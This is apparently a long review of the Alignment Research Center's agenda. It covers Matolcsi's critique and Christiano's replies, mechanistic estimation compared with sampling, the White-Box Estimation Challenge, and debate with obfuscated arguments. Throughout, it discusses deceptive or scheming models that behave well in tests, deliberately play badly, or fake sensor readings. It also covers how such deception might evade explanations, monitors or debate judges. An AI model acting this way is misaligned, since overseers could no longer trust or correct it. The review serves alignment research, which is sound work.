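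In 2022, Christiano anticipated that a sceptic might accuse ARC of playing a shell game by hiding the whole difficulty of alignment inside "finding explanations". His main answer was that much of the traditional difficulty is philosophical, since people can't define what they want. Once somebody defines an explanation, he argued, finding one becomes a search in which a computer can score the candidates, and reaching that point would be progress even if the search proved too hard. This is a good answer if the definition exists, but ARC didn't have one in 2022, so the answer relied partly on future work.

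### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi had complained that ARC kept postponing its hardest questions until it could handle empirical regularities, which are patterns a network has learned from its data that have no further explanation inside the network. He came to think that these regularities were the plan's central difficulty.

His example is GPT-2, an early language model, which continues the word "Barack" with "Obama". This has a cause in the world, since voters elected a man of that name in 2008, but no analysis of GPT-2's weights will recover the history of American politics. An explanation of the network should take it as given that the second word usually follows the first.

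But suppose a model behaves well in tests whenever the prompt asks it to. One could call this an empirical regularity too, but an explanation that included it as a brute fact would be worthless, because a deceptive model would show the same pattern in tests. ARC needed a way to accept the first fact without accepting the second.

The same difficulty arises even when nothing depends on facts about the outside world. ARC's 2024 list of unsolved subproblems includes the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. That value follows from the rules, but training may simply have adjusted a number in a chess network until the network won more games.

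### Deciding what is worth explaining

In 2025 ARC hoped to handle these cases without drawing a sharp line between them. It wanted to design a score that made the search explain whatever mattered and ignore the rest, within a computing budget set as a share of the compute used for training. ARC called this problem capacity allocation. The search would start with the easiest and most important parts, and it should have explained everything that could hide deception when the budget ran out.

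For this to work, the score has to treat "Obama" following "Barack" almost as an axiom. It also has to reward the search when it breaks "the model behaves nicely" into smaller claims, such as "the model wants power" and "behaving nicely in tests helps it get power", if those are the true causes. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for a language in which both would happen.

He thought the problem was more fundamental than missing details. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. Most people would say an explanation is better if it derives both facts from gravity. However, a score that rewards this could lead the search to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model doesn't use. There is no limit to how much work such discoveries might take, and the search could run out of resources before it reached anything related to deception.

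Matolcsi worried that the obvious repair, explaining only what the AI knows, might not mean anything definite. ARC was then studying a small network that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what that network understands. Ignoring facts about the world and explaining only the model's thinking does not help either. People do many things for reasons that they don't know and that psychologists could spend years uncovering, and Matolcsi expected AI systems to be similar.

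A commenter defended the plan by pointing out that ordinary training also involves choosing between memorising a fact and finding a general rule, and handles it. Nobody tells a network to memorise that Obama follows Barack but to look for a general rule about falling fruit. Gradient descent lowers the error, and the network somehow ends up with a sensible mix of the two. If explanations were scored in a way that closely paralleled training, the search for them might treat as axioms only what training had treated that way, and deception wouldn't be among them.

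Matolcsi wasn't persuaded by the comparison with training. Training favours simple networks that predict well, so it isn't very surprising that they store useful facts, but this preference doesn't get rid of scheming. The search for explanations has to uncover a scheme even when doing so makes nothing simpler and doesn't affect performance, while still ignoring every other irrelevant detail. The comparison gives no reason to expect the search to do both.

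### Explanations that depend on somebody's goals

Even a perfect account of a network's weights would leave out much of what determines its success. An AI that solves problems by running code depends on the program that runs the code, and one that searches the web or talks to people depends on what it finds or is told. ARC decided that an explanation should include "as much as the model knows" about such things. Matolcsi couldn't reconcile this with the aim of explaining why the AI actually succeeds rather than why it believes it will.

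People deal with this in everyday life by relying on what others are trying to do. Matolcsi expects to find food in the shop tomorrow because the staff are competent and their job is to fill the shelves, though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how it gets there. ARC called this a teleological explanation, and everyone needs such explanations in a world full of people and AI systems.

Explanations that rely on an agent's goals could let a deceptive AI go undetected. For example, the explanation for the SmartVault's cameras showing a diamond might be that a competent AI wants them to. That holds whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work, and the explanation relies on their goals. Matolcsi never learned how far ARC would allow explanations to rely on goals.

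### Assuming a slow but reliable judge

Most of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there relied on the assumption that developers have a reliable catastrophe detector, a program that determines whether a proposed action would be catastrophic. This assumption was meant to make capacity allocation easier. ARC also assumed that the detector is too slow to run on every action. If it were fast, developers could use it to block dangerous actions and would need no explanations.

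Such a detector might exist. Suppose developers have a weaker model they trust, *T*, and a stronger one they don't, *U*. With enough time to reason, *T* might match the answers that *U* gives immediately, and could then judge *U*'s actions. This works only if the extra time makes *T* good enough, and if *T* stays trustworthy while many copies of it debate for a very long time. Matolcsi remembered only a vague proposal for checking the second condition. ARC mostly hoped to learn from the easier problem and drop the assumption later.

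The reduction is attractive because a detector *C* narrows what developers have to explain. They can treat *U* and *C* as one program and ask why it almost never outputs "catastrophic". The explanation only has to cover the parts of *U* that affect *C*'s output, so developers can ignore apples and the Moon unless they matter to a catastrophe. But nobody had a plan for tracing the output back through *C* to find those parts.

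In safe distillation, ARC's name for the easier version of MAD, developers try to notice when *U* departs from *T*'s answer without running *T*. It is a special case of the detector problem because each question has a single safe answer. ARC thought it would have to solve safe distillation before MAD. The task isn't obviously impossible, since *U* learned to solve the same problems as *T* and the information needed to predict *T*'s answer ought to be somewhere in *U*.

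Matolcsi's chess example shows why he thought the assumption helped so little. *U* is the strong chess network, and *T* is the program that searches every line of play. With 30 legal moves in each position, even looking ten moves ahead means searching about 600 trillion lines. To detect when *U* deliberately plays badly, the method needs an explanation of why *U* and *T* agree the rest of the time.

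Matching parts of *U* to parts of *T* won't show this, because *U* contains nothing that corresponds to hundreds of trillions of lines of play. It has rules of thumb that proved useful in training, such as how much a queen is worth, and in 2025 ARC still counted those as empirical regularities. An explanation of the agreement would have to rely on the facts that the detector was supposed to let ARC avoid.

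Matolcsi thought more realistic pairs of models looked no better. If *T* reasons in long passages of text and *U* answers in a single step, it is unclear which parts of one would match which parts of the other. If both can search the web or consult people, the reason they agree depends partly on what they learn from those sources. The argument also seems circular, because finding the parts of *U* that matter to the detector appears to be the same task as explaining why *U* and *T* agree. He concluded that developers would still be detecting anomalies from a collection of examples, with or without a detector.

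A commenter suggested making the whole problem mathematical. One network could generate the situations from random numbers and another could act as the detector, so that "How often does *U* cause a catastrophe?" would be a precise question about known programs. But the first network has to be trained on real data, so explaining *U*'s behaviour means explaining that network too. The commenter agreed that this brings back the empirical regularities.

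Matolcsi compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic. One team studied tiny networks, which he likened to laying bricks in Liverpool. Another discussed how to use explanations that nobody could yet describe, which he likened to planning the road in New York. He put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about 0%, while his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. He thought the attempt might still produce a useful practical technique.

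### Hilton's narrower goal

Hilton replied first. He thought Matolcsi had described ARC's plan and its problems well, but he made a different case for the work. ARC could aim for a formal framework for heuristic arguments that was developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He thought such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's workings would be. He saw MAD as a way to test and refine the ideas, and as a part of the plan that ARC could revise.

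Under this defence, the work is no longer a reduction in the strict sense, because ARC can't argue that the framework would solve the original problem if it doesn't know what the framework will be for. The defence does make the work easier to justify, since general tools have often been useful in ways their inventors didn't plan.

Matolcsi granted that the framework would be exciting, but he thought his main objection still applied, because any method that works on arbitrary networks has to deal with what they learned from data. He suspected that even a method for many small networks doing simple calculations would run into empirical regularities. He asked Hilton for one goal that avoided these regularities and would still lead to a wide range of applications.

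After discussing it with others, Hilton replied that Matolcsi was "basically right". Any realistic model that might be misaligned has learned from real data, so no realistic use of the framework can avoid the question. The only exception they had found was estimating how often a mathematically defined catastrophe occurs in mathematically defined situations, and they didn't consider it compelling.

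He still preferred to work on explanations first. He didn't think empirical regularities were harder than explanations, and he expected them to become much more concrete once ARC had a definition. But he had moved towards Matolcsi's view and thought it worth working on both at once to some extent. This was a real concession about what the narrower problem contains, though it hardly changed the order of work.

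### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied in 2026 that he thought ARC's answers had become bolder and easier to prove wrong, whether or not Matolcsi would find them more comforting.

The biggest change is that ARC now holds it must explain everything in a purely computational system, where every input comes from a known rule. This includes facts like the value of a queen in chess. Christiano agreed that treating the queen's value as a brute fact had been frightening, because "the model tells the truth" could then be treated the same way. ARC should be able to work out from the rules of chess and the networks' weights how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. If it can't, it can't excuse the failure by appealing to an empirical regularity. Christiano calls purely computational systems a clean subproblem.

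He also thinks capacity allocation is no longer necessary, so nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation. ARC used to imagine choosing an explanation to suit a particular question, but it now wants one explanation of everything the network has learned. For a network with a trillion parameters, that explanation would have roughly a trillion parameters too. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network is. The network's behaviour also contains endless detail with no structure behind it, and a separate estimating procedure captures more of that detail the longer it runs. ARC's matching sampling principle concerns how well such a procedure can do.

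Real data still requires learned facts, and Christiano proposes to prefer simple ones. A tiny share of a model's parameters can represent the simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the fact that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model, because stating it requires describing the model. Someone could in theory have filtered the data to remove every case where the model misbehaves, but no sensible learning system would adopt such an elaborate hypothesis. ARC would learn a large collection of simple facts about the data and then derive the model's behaviour from them.

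Winer adds that the data and the model should be treated differently because training has adjusted the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has adjusted nature in that way. Developers can therefore measure how often people ask for homework help, but they shouldn't judge the model by its record alone. He makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. The distinction also seems weaker when a model's data comes largely from other AI systems, which may have been trained to please people too.

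Christiano answers that the explanation will include facts about outside tools, such as that a calculator gives correct results. ARC would learn these facts with the same flexible methods that train networks, aiming for roughly the facts the AI has learned. He admits that choosing which facts to learn is a capacity question, now about the environment instead of the model.

He agreed with Matolcsi that an aligned AI may fail to align a successor it builds, just as it may fail at other tasks, and ARC's plan doesn't guarantee otherwise. ARC would help automated researchers the way it tries to help human ones, by giving them better techniques.

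Christiano denies that ARC is playing a shell game. His denial depends on the part ARC has set aside, learning from real data, which he feels fairly good about. Matolcsi, the critic who knew the old plan best, thanked him for the update but did not judge the new plan, saying he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it constructively.

### Which objections are left

| Matolcsi's objection | Where it stood in 2026 |
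|---|---|
| There is no line between facts to explain and facts to accept | Answered for purely computational systems; for real data, ARC has a proposal it has not tested |
| Nobody can say which parts of a model deserve an explanation | Moved to the estimating procedure and to the choice of facts about the environment |
| Success depends on tools and people outside the model | Moved to a later stage of the work |
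| Explanations that rely on goals can hide deception | Partly open; ARC no longer promises anything about an AI's successors |
| Nobody knows how to find the explanations | Open, and harder than before |

The answer about computational systems is the most convincing because it removes an excuse, but it also makes the task much larger. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. He expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model.

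Matolcsi's apple example shows a weakness in the preference for simple facts. Gravity is a simple fact that explains both the apples and the Moon, so a strong enough preference for simplicity could again lead the search to look for Newton's law of gravity. Christiano's plan to learn roughly what the AI has learned should limit this, but he gives no precise rule for combining the two aims. He says ARC could test the approach fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

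The objection about goals has received the least attention. In a discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that an explanation would never include the claim that a chess model isn't trying to win. The estimated chance of winning would just be lower in games where it isn't trying. This is a reasonable answer for goals inside the model, but it doesn't settle how far an explanation may rely on the goals of the people and AI systems the model deals with, as in the example of the shop with full shelves.

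Whether ARC has narrowed its problem or only moved it therefore depends mostly on results with small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. In 2025 Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several such networks doing different tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic cases. He also feared that such tasks do not raise the questions that worry him, so success on them would not complete the reduction.

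ARC had not reached that point by the summer of 2026. Christiano wrote that it could not yet succeed even for the simplest networks, and he gave less than even odds that finding explanations would be tractable at all. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimate. He thought that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

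## Reducing explanation to estimating behaviour better than sampling does

Until 2025, ARC had no agreed test of whether an explanation of a network was good enough. Eric Neyman (2025) writes in *ARC progress update* that ARC had no particular benchmark for judging its own progress. ARC then chose a test that anybody can run. An explanation passes if a program that uses it estimates the network's behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Random sampling means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results, which is how developers usually measure performance.

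ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if a program derives it from the network's weights without assuming that untried inputs resemble the ones it has tried.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

ARC wants these estimates mainly for low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a network does something too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose a model does something catastrophic for one request in a billion. A test on a million random requests would miss this 999 times out of 1,000, but if the model handled a billion requests a day, it would cause about one catastrophe a day.

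Neyman describes a simple training scheme that needs such estimates. Developers build a catastrophe detector, search for the kinds of input that make the model trigger it, and train the model to trigger it less. At every step they need to know how likely a catastrophe is, and sampling is far too slow if catastrophes are rare.

Knowing how the network works can make estimating the probability of a catastrophe much faster than sampling. In Neyman's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 inputs to estimate this probability, while estimating the conditions separately takes roughly a million. But the estimate is right only if the conditions are independent.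 A scheming model might bring about all three together, in which case the true probability could be as high as one in a million and the explanation would have to include the connection between them.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested low probability estimation on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They estimated how often a model would choose a particular unlikely output on random inputs of a specified kind, using two groups of methods. Importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the rare output, then correct the estimate to account for the search. Activation extrapolation methods fit a probability distribution to the model's scores on ordinary inputs and extend it to the rare case. Both groups did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

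That is awkward for ARC, because importance sampling requires finding examples of the failure. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No search would find such an input, but ARC still wants developers to be able to train the behaviour out.

### One neuron

A single neuron shows how calculation can beat sampling. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the input *z* follows N(0, *s*²), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The mean output is

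E[max(0, *z*)] = ∫₀^∞ *z* · e^(−*z*²/2*s*²) / (*s*√(2π)) d*z* = *s*/√(2π) ≈ 0.399*s*.

The output has a standard deviation of about 0.584*s*, so an average over 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.584*s*/√10,000, or about 0.0058*s*. That is 1.5% of the answer, and each further correct digit takes 100 times as many samples. The formula is exact and takes almost no computation.

The advantage is greater for rare events. The input exceeds 5*s* about once in 3.5 million draws. Ten thousand samples will almost certainly contain no such input, so sampling would give an estimate of zero, while the bell curve formula gives the correct probability.

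### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling for the same cost. Eric Neyman's version gives the network two inputs: a context *c*, which sets the question, and a random input *x*. Let *M*_θ(*c*, *x*) be the output of a network with parameters θ. For every kind of network there should be an estimator *G*, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than θ, such that for any tolerance ε:

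1. *G* takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² random inputs.
2. Averaged over random contexts, *G* estimates the mean of *M*_θ(*c*, *x*) with a squared error no larger than a sampler's would be with those 1/ε² inputs.
3. *G* is mechanistic.

Without the context, the principle would be trivial, because the explanation could simply contain the answer.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives an example. The task is to estimate what share of the numbers below 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do. A sampler would estimate 52%. A mechanistic estimator starts from 50% and treats each number as unrelated to the others, so it adjusts only for the 1,000 numbers checked, and its estimate rises to about 50.000002%.

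If the numbers behave as though they were unrelated, the true share is probably within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 50%, and the sampler is off by two points. If they don't, the mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong. ARC claims that there would then be a reason, which somebody could give the estimator as an explanation.

Neyman uses a circuit of logic gates to show why such an estimator should do at least as well as sampling. The circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, although a rough calculation predicts 50%. Sampling about 10,000 inputs can detect the difference. Several gates may reuse the same bits, which would explain it. But it may instead be that only the first ten bits matter and 502 of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1, with no further explanation. An estimator given those ten bits can still run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact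 answer. If it has time for only 512, it can assume 50% for the rest and still do slightly better than sampling.

An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. While one algorithm trains the network, another tracks the training and builds the explanation under the same limits on time and memory. If this doubles the computation needed for training, Neyman considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. This standard is looser than ARC's 2021 rule, which allowed a solution to ELK to use only slightly more computation than ordinary training.

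The principle is also weaker than low probability estimation requires. Suppose a failure has probability *p* and a sampler uses *N* inputs. The sampler's average squared error is about *p*/*N*. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of *p*², which is smaller whenever *p* is below 1/*N*. So for any failure too rare for a sampler to find, this estimator also matches sampling, even though it is useless.

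Neyman hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. This claim goes beyond what the principle requires, and ARC's plan for rare catastrophes depends on it.

### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, extends the one-neuron calculation to a whole network. It summarizes the values in each layer with a series of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure features such as skew and relationships among three or more neurons, and are all zero for a bell curve.

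The algorithm never runs the network on an input. It works like this:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, whose distribution the developers have specified.
2. Work out the cumulants of the weighted sums that enter the next layer. This follows directly from the weights.
3. Work out what the activation function, such as ReLU, does to those cumulants. The algorithm approximates the function by a series of polynomials and keeps the first few terms.
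4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and give the mean of the output as the estimate.

A very small network shows where the errors come from. It applies ReLU to each of two independent inputs from N(0, 1). A neuron in the next layer subtracts one result from the other and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean 0 and variance 2 × 0.341 = 0.682. If the difference were normally distributed, the neuron's mean output would be 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329, but the true mean is 0.282.

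The estimate is 17% too high because the difference doesn't follow a bell curve; for example, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time. The third-order cumulant is zero here, and including the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.313. Sampling 10,000 inputs would be much more accurate, with an error of about 0.005.

The result changes in a wide network, because the sum of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. If the second-layer neuron added 128 of these values and subtracted another 128, the simple estimate would be off by about 0.04%. Sampling would take roughly 14 million inputs to match that accuracy.

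### Wide random networks

ARC showed in May 2026 that this advantage can hold in networks with several layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), basic networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The weights are random, as they are before training, and each is drawn from N(0, 2/*n*), where *n* is the number of neurons per layer. The program receives the weights of one particular network and estimates its mean output over random inputs.

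A sampler needs about 1/ε² inputs to reach a mean squared error of ε². Each input takes about *n*² steps, for a total of *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only about *n*/ε² steps, a factor of *n* fewer. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a mean squared error ε² no larger than about 1/*n*². It covers the average over random networks, so the algorithm may do badly on a particular one. The step counts also leave out constant factors, which grow with depth.

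They therefore tested the algorithms on networks up to 256 neurons wide. They used ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, and ran about 17 billion inputs through each network to find the right answer. At a width of 256, their faster versions compared with sampling as follows:

| Hidden layers | Result for the same number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
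| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often did worse than sampling in actual running time, because nobody had seriously tried to optimise the code.

Wu and colleagues also tested their algorithm on rare events by estimating how often a value inside a network with four hidden layers would exceed 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%, while a sampler using the same amount of computation would usually see no such event. It beat every other method they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. This is the best evidence so far that mechanistic estimates can do better on rare events than the matching sampling principle requires,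 though it covers only random networks.

Two corrections to the 2022 method made the result possible. In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is small, so a few terms of the series in step 3 are enough to calculate it. But a neuron's own variance isn't small, so dropping the later terms causes a large error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances and similar quantities separately. In some versions of the method, they also track one total from the next order of cumulants. Without these corrections, the error stops shrinking as networks get wider.

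The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that it found the corrections only because it had set out to beat sampling. This is a good argument for the 2025 change of goal, since ARC had held the general idea for years and discovered what was wrong with it by working toward a measurable target.

### AlgZoo

Training makes the problem much harder, even for tiny networks. ARC has closely studied three of its AlgZoo networks that read a list one number at a time and find the second-largest.

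| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Everything |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less everything |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Some of the neurons |

For a list of two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, the network has to pick the smaller. Each list is a point on a plane, which the network divides into wedges. Within a wedge, its choice depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers set by the weights, while the right choice depends on the sign of *x*₀ − *x*₁. Near the line where the two inputs are equal, *a*₀ and *a*₁ differ by about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only in two thin slivers, which cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or one part in 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate, which a sampler would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to find.

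Checking every wedge becomes impractical as the lists get longer. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using near-symmetries in the weights and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It also built a better network by hand using what it had learned, and that network is right 99.99% of the time.

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out approximately what five of them do. One of these neurons tracks the largest number before the most recent one. Most of the other eleven have many more connections, and the small errors in ARC's account of each neuron add up. ARC could not use this partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy well, and says that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

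Network size isn't the obstacle, since Wu and colleagues beat sampling on a random network with 327,680 weights, while ARC can't match sampling on a trained network with 432. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a commenter reported a tool that derives the larger AlgZoo network's accuracy from its weights, but the code was private. Even a correct figure for one network wouldn't meet ARC's challenge, which asks for a method that also works after noise is added to the weights.

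### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked outsiders to improve its methods for random networks. Contestants write a program that receives a network's weights and estimates its mean outputs within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, opened a warm-up round on 28 May 2026.

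| Round | Neurons per layer (*n*) | Layers (*L*) | *L*/*n* | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 |

The ratio *L*/*n* matters because Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error grows no faster than (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *K* is the highest order of cumulant they track. In the warm-up round, the best programs seemed to combine ARC's third-order method with small trained networks. For the next round, AIcrowd announced networks four times as deep (*Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best programs in that round tended to use variations of sampling (*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

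In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the participant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the contestants' write-ups with the help of a language model. Several strong entries ran the network on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. One team used a mechanistic calculation for the early layers to correct its sampled answer, which cut the error by 17.6%. The team also entered a purely mechanistic program. On 30 test networks, its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but about eight times the error from carefully spaced inputs.

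ARC's expectation was about the best possible methods, so a few weeks of competition can't refute it, but the first evidence from deep networks pointed against it. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation could compete. This change lowers the conjectured limit on the third-order error by a factor of 512. ARC also offers a prize for the best algorithmic idea, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over heavy sampling and finely tuned constants.

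These choices are sensible for a contest meant to produce better mechanistic methods, but they make Phase 2 a weaker test of the matching sampling principle, which is supposed to hold for every kind of network, including deep and narrow ones. In September, one team that tracked third-order cumulants and a simplified version of the fourth-order ones reported errors at most about 25% larger than the leaders', though its program used over 50% more computation.

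Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The prizes depend on a final run on networks that no contestant has seen, and its results do not appear to be public as of early December.

### From an estimate to a safer AI

According to Winer, ARC hopes the program that monitors training will turn each new piece of structure into advice for an estimator, which will estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the network to lower that probability.

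The Alignment Research Center (ARC) so far has results only for networks with random weights, which is how every network begins training. Cumulant propagation works on these networks because their high-order cumulants are small. Training can make particular cumulants large, for example by creating a neuron that responds only when five others are active together. ARC suspects that the estimator could use advice to identify which cumulants to track, with the advice updated after every training step. It compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction and updating the advice to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

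In 2025 ARC was trying this on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final set of weights. It had worked out what the advice should contain but not how to use it efficiently. Eric Neyman also wants to estimate random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly and can in theory carry out any computation. He thinks solving these might be major progress towards the whole principle.

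Handling real data is another unsolved part of the plan, because nobody has a formula for the requests that people send to a chatbot. Winer's simplest case is a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. Developers can use *T* examples to estimate the mean and then calculate the network's average output from it. For one ReLU neuron with input from N(0, 1), the squared error is about 0.25/*T*, compared with 0.34/*T* for running the examples through the neuron. The error is 27% smaller, but it shrinks no faster as *T* grows. The calculation also assumes that the data follow a bell curve, and a small mistake about the tails could greatly affect estimates for rare events. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan, where the empirical regularities that worried Matolcsi also come up again.

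Developers would then have to train on the estimates. A rare dangerous event may never occur during ordinary training, so the network wouldn't learn to avoid it. Training on a mechanistic estimate could account for an event that has never happened. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, in which a small random network was the teacher and an even smaller student network learned to imitate it using only estimates of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may get worse as the student stops being random.

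Training on an estimate also creates a new danger, because it favours networks that the estimator rates as safe, including any it rates as safe by mistake. To address this, ARC proposes that the program that builds the explanation also track how training selects the network and pass information about that selection to the estimator. Nobody has shown that this works for a realistic network.

Even if every step of the reduction worked, the estimates would be only as good as the detector. In the SmartVault, the owners could use them to learn how often the cameras will show an empty pedestal, but not how often a thief will leave a convincing fake. Handling such cases would still require something like mechanistic anomaly detection, so success at estimation would not solve ELK.

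Estimating behaviour better than sampling does could still help against deceptive models that behave well in training. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that a mechanistic score could penalise a model for what it would do in situations that developers can't create in the lab.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano wrote in August 2026 that ARC's plan rests mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, and he puts this at "less than 50-50".

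He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. These goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, including for models trained on real data, and to get estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. He regards the work as a backup, since he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He thinks ARC might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

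If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. This is a much better answer than ARC could give in 2021 to the charge that reductions never lead to a solved problem. Other people can now measure an estimator's error and how much compute it uses, and Phase 1 of the contest showed that the results can be unfavourable to ARC. ARC has also solved one small part of the problem by proving that it could beat sampling on wide random networks, as it had set out to do.

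But Christiano doesn't name a result that would make ARC stop. He says ARC will give up on any method that scales worse than training does, but it could then try another method. No experiment can refute the matching sampling principle, because it claims only that a good estimator exists and because "mechanistic" has no exact definition. ARC would therefore have to use its judgement to decide that the second bet has failed. The 432-parameter network would be a good test case, since ARC chose it, has studied it at length and has said exactly what would count as success. If ARC did give up, that would end this approach and leave ELK as open as it was in 2021.

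## Reducing the weakness of AI debate to obfuscated arguments

Before founding ARC, Christiano helped narrow a problem in AI debate, and work on the narrower problem has since led to theorems. Debate is a training method that he, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge with limited time and knowledge decides which one won, and the winner gets the reward. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, training should favour honest answers even to questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

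The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first AI traces through the function, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a library. The first AI then cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that the installed version is different, so the judge only has to check a version number.

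The 2018 proposal came with a proof that a judge who does a modest amount of work can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems with no known fast solution. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find a false step if there is one.

### Debates between people

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to block these strategies. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

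Barnes and Christiano had no fix for a tactic they call an obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Dishonest debaters could often do this. The debater starts with a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports their answer, then support the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, they have probably collected enough false claims to support almost anything. Questioning the debater doesn't help, because they don't know which claims are false.

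Irving and others had warned years earlier that debaters with limited computing power might face arguments they couldn't refute. The experiments showed that people could produce such arguments in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question the team was studying. Honest arguments looked similar. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the conclusion.

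### One false step in a hundred

Suppose a dishonest debater splits an argument into 100 steps. The conclusion depends on all of them, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent can only pick a step at random, so a judge who checks one step catches the error 1 time in 100. An honest argument of the same length passes every time, so one check barely helps the judge tell the two apart.

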